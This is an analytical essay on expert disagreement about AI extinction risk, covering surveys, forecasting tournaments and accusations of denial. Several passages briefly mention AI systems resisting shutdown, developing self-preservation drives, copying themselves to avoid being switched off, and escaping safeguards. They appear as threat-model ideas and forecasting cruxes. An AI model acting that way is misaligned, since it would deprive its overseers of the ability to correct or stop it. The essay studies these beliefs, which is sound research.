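Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58 per cent, and for the alignment problem itself it was 33. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it fairly well or better.)

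Less familiar respondents were also less worried. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. If he is right, denial isn't needed to explain a low estimate of the risk, because a researcher who has never met the argument that a machine might resist being switched off will naturally assume that switching it off is easy.

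But the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of this correlation, because their job involves both knowing the terms and worrying about the risk. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on Field's five-point scale of familiarity, and familiarity made no difference within either group, the correlation would still be roughly −0.17.

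People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field tested the ignorance explanation more directly by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short passages. One was by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance keeps estimates low, the warnings should have raised concern more than the magazine article did. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect from the readings. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading is no substitute for knowing the literature. The result is a reason to doubt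 that a brief explanation would change many minds, but it is little evidence about the effect of a longer one.

Denial could also cause researchers' ignorance of AI safety. A researcher who finds the subject upsetting may avoid talks and papers about it and so never learn the terms. A survey would record her as uninformed, just like a colleague who was busy with computer vision. Looking at what else researchers don't know helps to distinguish the two cases. In Field's survey, 41 per cent of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard but specialised machine learning tool that nobody has a motive to avoid. Researchers are often ignorant of specialities next to their own, so specialisation probably explains much of their ignorance of AI safety too.

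Researchers have also asked for more work on AI safety. In 2016, 47 per cent of those surveyed wanted it to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68 per cent did in a later survey, whose respondents reported moderate familiarity with AI safety on average. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted more safety research. "Safety" can mean ordinary reliability as well as preventing extinction, but people trying not to think about a problem would be unlikely to ask for more research on it.

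An experiment could detect avoidance directly by comparing how often researchers abandon a survey when they are about to read a frightening passage and when they are about to read a dull one. If they quit more often before the frightening passage, ignorance could not explain the difference, because they would have learned the missing information by reading on.

### Experts, the public and employers

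AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI in general. Portfolio reports that in the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. Experts and the public both wanted more regulation. Pew's sample included 1,013 experts.

If normalcy bias affects everyone, it should make the public calm too, so it cannot easily explain that gap. Something must differ between the groups, such as their knowledge, familiarity with AI, stake in it or reasons for entering the field. Also, Pew's question was about AI's overall effect, and a person can expect that to be good while fearing a small chance of a terrible outcome.

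O'Donovan and colleagues compared their researchers with a 2023 official survey of the British public, which gives some idea of where the gap comes from. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed far more over benefits. Thirty-six per cent of the public thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of researchers. In another survey the paper cites, 41 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public. Researchers in denial about the dangers should have named fewer harms or rated the risks lower. Their answers could still be biased, though, since someone who wants to feel good about her job can exaggerate its benefits without denying its dangers.

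A more precise prediction is that people with a larger financial or career stake give lower estimates of catastrophe risk. Field's results allow a rough comparison by employer. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Academia | Industry | Safety research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
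| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

People in industry were calmer than academics on the first two statements and more cautious on the last two. The averages imply that the survey included only about 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers. With so few people, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the 0.30 points between industry and academia on the first statement. Safety researchers' answers did differ noticeably from those of the other groups, but they may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

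O'Donovan and colleagues had a much larger sample. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits an affiliation effect. But they were also slightly more likely to name job losses as their main worry (9 per cent, compared with 7), and O'Donovan and colleagues do not report a difference on existential risk.

Neither survey tests the prediction properly, because both sorted people by employer without measuring what they stood to lose, and neither asked for a probability of extinction. A better test would ask the AI Impacts question of people whose shareholdings are known. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, which is plausible for answers so spread out, researchers would need roughly 310 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points.

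Staff at leading laboratories have some of the largest stakes, and several of them give high estimates. Evan Hubinger's is more than 10 per cent, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that his job at Anthropic is to align AI with human values. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss.

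These people show that having a stake doesn't always produce a low estimate, but they can't show how a stake affects estimates on average. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

### Ten per cent, and back to work

Whether a median of 5 or 10 per cent is too low depends on the evidence, and superforecasters tend to give even lower figures. But a 5 or 10 per cent risk is very high by the standards of other industries. Spread evenly over a century, a 10 per cent risk is about 1 in 950 a year. That is roughly ten times the international target for severe core damage at an existing nuclear plant, which is a far less serious outcome than human extinction.

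High estimates of catastrophic risk seem to have puzzlingly little effect on how fast researchers want AI to develop. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, researchers chose the global pace of AI development that would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four per cent chose a slower pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a faster one. Since 51 per cent put the risk of human extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, at least one respondent in six probably gave an estimate that high and did not choose a slower pace.

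A researcher can consistently believe that AI might cause extinction and still work on it. She may expect AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill millions, or fear that a slowdown would only help the least careful developers. She may also think that her own decisions make no difference, though that excuse is weaker than it sounds. If leaving her job lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save about 8,300 lives in expectation, out of 8.3 billion. If someone equally capable replaced her the next day, the expected saving would be close to zero. Her choice depends on which case is closer to the truth, and she can't determine that from her estimate of the overall risk.

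A researcher who gives a probability of catastrophe in a survey may not have absorbed what it means. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understand them and are caught in a race. Coxon is only one observer and had just resigned in protest, but he describes two different problems. People who haven't absorbed the danger might change course if they did, while people caught in a race already understand it and would need their competitors to stop as well.

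A researcher's everyday conduct rarely shows whether she believes her own estimate of the risk. Paying into a pension is consistent with believing that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because that leaves a 90 per cent chance that she will need the money. Staying in her job is also weak evidence of disbelief. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't think his work there reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

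## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreement

In the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, superforecasters estimated the risk from AI at about an eighth of the AI specialists' figure. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions, and they have no career in AI to protect. If salaries and shares kept the specialists calm, superforecasters should have given the higher estimate.

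### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Over four stages, they first made their own forecasts and then joined teams in which the two groups tried to persuade each other.

Tournaments usually reward forecasters for accuracy once the outcome is known, which is impossible if the outcome is extinction. Before this tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The organisers therefore tried paying bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants'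 forecasts.

The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for nuclear war come from a reader's comment below it. The AI figures come from *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

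| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war when the gap is measured in percentage points, but the specialists' estimates were between seven and eight times as high in both cases. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war. Superforecasters gave low estimates in general, so they probably weren't in denial about AI in particular. Normalcy bias could explain their low estimates, but so could taking the outside view, since nothing has wiped out humanity yet.

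The specialists may have been unusual too. According to comments on the announcement, 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Many effective altruists give priority to existential risk. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that specialists who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are more open than most to unusual ideas.

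It is also unclear how meaningful any of these small numbers are. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million, enough to turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million. One of the institute's employees expected the wording to matter less to specialists, who had mostly made up their minds beforehand, and to superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but an effect smaller than a factor of a million could still be large.

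### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI achieved on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

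| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events all depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to treat them as closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. The olympiad result alone was 3.7 times as probable on the specialists' forecast as on the superforecasters'. If the four events had been independent, the whole set would have been about 65 times as probable on the specialists' forecasts.

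Normalcy bias would explain these misses, but not the same people's forecasts about climate technology, where they expected far too much change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. In all six cases the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology.

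Wishful thinking doesn't explain the pattern well either. It could explain the optimism about clean energy, but few people would have feared a computer winning a mathematics medal enough to convince themselves it wouldn't happen.

Across all the questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

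Accuracy scores are bad at detecting normalcy bias about rare events. A common score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If 20 possible upheavals each have a 5 per cent chance and one of them happens, a forecaster who gives each a 5 per cent chance scores 0.0475, while one who gives each no chance scores 0.05, which is only slightly worse.

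| Forecast for every upheaval | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.0500 |
| 5% (correct) | 0.0475 |
| 15% | 0.0575 |

A forecaster who thinks upheavals are impossible scores nearly as well as one who estimates their probability exactly, and better than one who gives three times the true probability. Someone could therefore build an excellent record by ruling out upheavals and still be no help on the most important question, which is how likely they are.

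The institute also compared participants' accuracy so far with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. This undercuts a popular argument for the sceptics, that the best forecasters see the least danger and everyone else should defer to them. Superforecasters earned their title on other questions, mostly about events within the next two years, and had no overall advantage on this tournament's questions. The result equally undercuts the idea that low estimates come from people who are bad at predicting things. But the groups differed so little in skill that a modest link between accuracy and views on extinction would have been hard to detect.

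### Why nobody budged

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. Their evidence comes from the strongest believers in AI risk, who gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and who overestimated how much risk other people saw.

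That is one of the few findings that directly supports the charge that the worried are biased. But a person who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it far surpasses human ability would give alarming forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024 even without any bias. The institute also found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This does not necessarily support the sceptics, because anyone whose own answer is typical will find it easier to guess the typical answer.

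Honest people don't have to converge when they hear the same argument. If a superforecaster and a specialist agree that an argument has a likelihood ratio of 3, Bayes' rule raises the superforecaster's estimate from 0.38 to 1.1 per cent and the specialist's from 3 to 8.5 per cent, so the gap between them grows from 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Learning that a well-informed person disagrees should bring them closer, but it seems to have had little effect.

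Some participants blamed the format. They had argued in written comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten what he was thinking. The institute's next study dealt with most of these complaints.

### Eight weeks with the other side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration from April and May 2023, in which people with opposing views studied their disagreement together. The researchers recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about it. Effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the worried participants. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on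 the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Little of this change came from the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three had apparently underestimated how readily people would respond, which is weak evidence of abnormalcy bias.

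This is the best evidence that people can keep low estimates without being ignorant or avoiding information. The sceptics spent two working weeks on the subject, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics also treated the danger as a real possibility. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

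The two sides also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change someone's estimate. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. Commonly discussed topics such as AI's effect on the economy were weaker cruxes.

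This helps to explain why being wrong about AI progress needn't move a sceptic very far. The median sceptic already thought there was a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group said 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would happen next, and Rosenberg and colleagues list four main points:

- how soon AI would be far beyond human ability in every relevant field
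- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether it would remain hard to kill everybody
- how well society would respond

A moderate disagreement on each point can produce an enormous one at the end. Suppose, as a simplification, that extinction requires powerful AI and then all four of these things to go badly. A sceptic who gives each a 19 per cent chance and a worried participant who gives each 69 per cent will arrive at

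0.90 × 0.19⁴ ≈ 0.12%

0.88 × 0.69⁴ ≈ 20%

The two groups' final median estimates of the probability that killing every human being will become easy were 19 and 69 per cent. A person could give the lower estimate without being deluded. But a slight bias on each point would compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so its overall effect could be large even if it were almost impossible to notice in any one answer.

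The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The worried participants gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. A large part of the dispute was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

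A critic could call the later date a comfortable form of denial, since the sceptic admits the danger but places it four centuries after their own death. Someone who sincerely thinks the world changes slowly would also give a late date, so it is hard to tell denial from sincere belief by the date alone.

Rosenberg and colleagues allow that motives may influence such beliefs. They ask how much of the beliefs comes from explicit argument, how much from a general picture of the world that people struggle to put into words, and how much from influences that have nothing to do with truth. One crux that both groups found highly informative was whether their own peers would change their minds. Bénabou's model of shared denial would predict something like that, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. *Risk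 Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025, subtitled *Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

### What people say on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to map the same dispute without the opponents' cooperation. They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with researchers and entrepreneurs. Two language models separately divided each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models also added unstated premises that a guest's argument depended on.

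Koçak and colleagues sorted premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, which gave 9,182 pairs, and looked for points where the two could not both be right. The table compares how often each kind of premise was the underlying source of disagreement with how often it appeared in the arguments.

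| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of underlying disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, and he expects good AI systems to help defeat bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks systems that rewrite themselves will escape any safeguard, and that there will be no second chance after the first failure. Different beliefs about what causes what could explain disagreements like this one, and Rosenberg and colleagues also found that experts differ in this way.

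Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the extraction, not the later comparison of pairs. One interviewer chose the guests, and a frequent guest's arguments can appear in hundreds of pairs.

The bigger problem is that a guest's stated reasons may not be the ones that convinced him. Koçak and colleagues say they analyse expressed reasoning and make no claim about why anyone holds a view. If Kunda is right that even wishful people need a respectable justification, a researcher in denial would talk on the podcast about gradual progress and safeguards, just as a researcher with no such motive would. The study supports the rival explanation by showing that experts disagree about cause and effect, but it can't show that these disagreements came before their conclusions.

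Guests seldom accused each other of bias. Koçak and colleagues grouped arguments that relied on the same mechanism and found six guests who argued that complacency, denial or motivated thinking was holding back work on safety. Worried guests reached 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk between them, so the charge of denial was a minor theme even in their arguments. On the other side, one guest attributed talk of existential risk to prominent male scientists' fear of losing their status as the cleverest person in the room to a machine. Two more thought the public expected a takeover because of a century of robot stories.

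### The expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists predicted when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) would arrive and how quickly AI would progress to longer tasks on a METR benchmark. They also answered again a question from the panel's first round, in the summer of 2025, about how AI would affect human society by 2040.

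Asking forecasters the same question again shows whether they change their minds as AI advances. If the panel's superforecasters come to expect larger effects after AI has progressed faster than they predicted, it will be hard to accuse them of stubbornly believing that things will stay as they are. If they hardly change their forecasts, normalcy bias will look more likely, although people who are slow to respond to any kind of news would give the same answers.

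Some of the panel's figures need careful reading. One early question asked what percentage of panellists would eventually describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 per cent, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as the chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate would have given the same answer if she expected 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the panel.

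Two of the newest rounds could help separate the explanations for low estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, first from any source and then directly from AI. Normalcy bias should lower both estimates, whereas a stake in AI should mainly lower the second. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next round, on benefits such as a 10-year rise in life expectancy. Together the two rounds show which panellists expect the rise in life expectancy but not the catastrophe, as wishful thinkers would, and which doubt both. The comparison has to follow individuals because group medians could hide a mixture of the two.

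### Slow change, or a smarter species

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to die out quickly. The worried participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Both groups took an outside view, but they disagreed about which past cases are similar to AI.

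The choice matters more than any later reasoning. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an ordinary technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity this century, and that the arrival of a smarter species has a 50 per cent chance. If she is 99 per cent sure that AI belongs with ordinary technologies, her estimate should be

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

which is five times the sceptics' median. To get down to 0.12 per cent, she would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the comparison with a smarter species is wrong. Put this way, the sceptics look overconfident, and a critic could reasonably suspect that the comparison never got a fair hearing because it was so strange.

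But there are good reasons to distrust the comparison. Mammoths did not design humans, test them or decide whether to release them. The extinctions also took thousands of years, and many animals survived. If every frightening analogy deserves a 1 per cent weight, people can justify any amount of fear by thinking of enough analogies. Sceptics doubted that long theoretical arguments help much in predicting the future, and a forecaster who ignores most such arguments will usually be right to do so. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories have no separate place for disputes over what counts as good evidence.

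The outside view is a sound method when a forecaster has considered which past cases are relevant and would change her mind if the present case stopped resembling them. It becomes normalcy bias when she keeps relying on the familiar cases whatever happens. After 80 hours of argument, the sceptics had clearly considered the question. Researchers can test whether they would change their minds, because the sceptics said in advance what would persuade them, mainly real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

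Rosenberg and colleagues give a numerical example of such a commitment. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent identifies an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening, and commits to moving to 3.4 per cent if it happens and 0.4 per cent if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecaster with a sound method will raise her estimate as promised, while one with normalcy bias will find a reason not to count it. The same test applies to worried forecasters. In the matching example, a participant at 25 per cent has promised to drop to 6.2 per cent if a reassuring event occurs, and she too would be showing bias if she found a reason not to.

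Most of these questions resolve in 2030, but some outcomes will give much stronger evidence than others about whether superforecasters or specialists forecast better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave 9 per cent. If he does, specialists will have given that outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.09 times the probability that specialists did, because both groups thought it very likely.

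## Accusations of denial in the AI debate, and what they prove

Surveys and tournaments show what experts believe about AI risk, but rarely why they came to believe it. A few researchers have tried to explain their own beliefs. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, who spent most of his career making AI more capable and now works on AI safety.

### Bengio's two explanations

In 2023 Bengio wrote that he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of AI systems smarter than people. He understood the argument but hadn't taken in what it meant for his own career. He still felt good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe.

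He also gave a more ordinary reason. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and by August 2023 he was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

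The new forecast could account for most of his change of mind. Suppose he had always thought that human-level AI would bring a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and had once put the chance of getting it within 20 years at 5 per cent. (Both numbers are invented.) His estimate of the danger over those 20 years would have been

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

and after the new forecast it would have been at least

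0.90 × 0.10 = 9%

That is 18 times as high, and the calculation doesn't involve his feelings at all.

But Bengio's feelings changed in the same period. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he said that he hadn't taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that "love, not fear" had made him change direction. In January 2026 he called his old attitude motivated cognition. He had expressed the same idea without the term in 2023, when he wrote that people tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments.

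His testimony can't separate the two explanations, because ChatGPT gave him new evidence and painful thoughts within a few months of each other. Stronger evidence of denial would come from a researcher who had always expected human-level AI within 20 years and had still avoided thinking about the danger.

Other researchers' experiences don't settle the question either. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun made their names with the same technology and shared the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel prize. Hinton also became more worried after ChatGPT, according to Goldman, while LeCun has said he doesn't think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. If pride in that work keeps LeCun calm, it is unclear why it didn't do the same for Bengio and Hinton.

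Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, describes a different obstacle in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. He writes that as late as 2018, getting academics to agree on any acknowledgement of extinction risk from AI was "like pulling teeth" because they were afraid of looking weird. Yampolskiy tells a similar story about a paper on deliberately malicious AI. Some senior researchers contacted its authors because they worried about its effect on AI research funding. People who keep quiet to protect their reputations or grants may still believe in the danger. They are more like the climate scientists who understated their conclusions than like people in denial.

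### How well people know their own reasons

Even a sincere account of one's own thinking can be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe what causes their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

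Another of their experiments is closer to the AI debate. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm, and half saw one in which he was cold. Most who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less. But his accent was the same in both versions, and most who saw the warm one found it attractive. Disliking the man had put the students who saw the cold version off his accent. In the same way, an expert who dislikes the conclusion of an argument about AI might find fault with one of its premises and sincerely believe that she noticed the fault first.

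Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour with general theories of why people act, and are right when the theory happens to fit. Bengio seems to do this openly, since he introduces his explanation with the psychological term for it. His account is therefore good evidence that a thoughtful person finds the theory plausible in his own case, but weaker evidence that the theory is true.

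Memory makes the problem worse. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, in which volunteers wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely came to agree more with what they had written. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held the same opinion then. A researcher who has become frightened of AI might likewise remember being more frightened in the past than he was. He could then believe that he had half known about the danger and looked away, when at the time he had thought it was remote.

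This argument has limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to work out how people had actually chosen. People's descriptions were often highly accurate, more so than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

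Morris and colleagues also found that people described their own choices more accurately than informed observers did. This doesn't confirm Bengio's account, because choosing a home is much simpler than forming a view of AI over a long career. Bengio could be wrong about himself, though his critics and admirers have even less evidence than he does. But the finding does give reason to doubt anyone who claims to know why a stranger dismisses AI risk.

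### What the accusers say

Russell's chapter on the sceptics includes a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes it as a collection of what Russell considers the stupidest arguments, all by well-known AI researchers. One argument Russell mentions is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI. Another is that nothing physical, including intelligence, can be infinite, so fears of superintelligence are overblown. Russell accepts that reasonable objections might exist but says he has "yet to see such an objection".

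Bad arguments are weak evidence of denial, since people often argue badly for true beliefs they have never had to defend. Relying on the calculator argument would be stronger evidence in an expert who had studied the question for years.

Russell also answers some better arguments. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

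Russell answers Kelly's argument on its merits, but he also counts it among the "forms of denial". He seems to use the word for any claim that the problem isn't real, whatever the reason for making it. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Russell says some of these claims come from something like wishful thinking, while others are more substantial. Readers who take "denial" in its psychological sense will think he is accusing more people of self-deception than he is.

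Yampolskiy compares the AI industry to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies, which dismissed concerns about climate change "despite knowing better". But companies that knew better were misleading other people, so the comparison gives more reason to distrust AI companies' public statements than to think their researchers have deceived themselves.

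He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's self-worth. Someone who can't feel good about being inferior to a computer may deny that such a computer is coming, even if it is. But a podcast guest in the study by Koçak and colleagues used nearly the same motive to explain why famous scientists exaggerate the danger. If the fear of being outclassed can lead scientists either to dismiss AI risk or to exaggerate it, knowing that a scientist has this fear doesn't help predict which she will do.

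In 2023 Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher, published a longer survey of the sceptics. They promise in the introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they can't in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. The second position is easier to defend, and most of what follows concerns the arguments.

Critch is more specific about the biases he has in mind. He chose ones that he thought had held up when researchers repeated the original experiments, and asked how they might mislead a team building a dangerous AI system:

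- People overestimate how much control they have over events.
- Teams keep investing in a failing design because of what they have already spent, and software teams seem especially prone to this.
- People come to like things they see often, so developers may come to trust a system just by working with it.
- People think that they are at less risk than their peers.

Some items are stronger than others. A review of 208 experiments found the effect of repeated exposure on liking "robust and reliable", but liking something is different from thinking it is safe. Psychologists still dispute how much of the evidence for optimism bias, the last item, is an artifact of their methods.

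At least one of these biases could also affect people who are worried about AI. A campaigner who has spent ten years warning of catastrophe would find it hard to admit that the warnings were mistaken. Critch also lists people's insensitivity to the size of a problem, which he says can make them overestimate or underestimate a risk. He concentrated on underestimation because he didn't think that exaggerated fears were holding back AI development. That is a reason to care more about underestimation, but it doesn't show which mistake experts are making.

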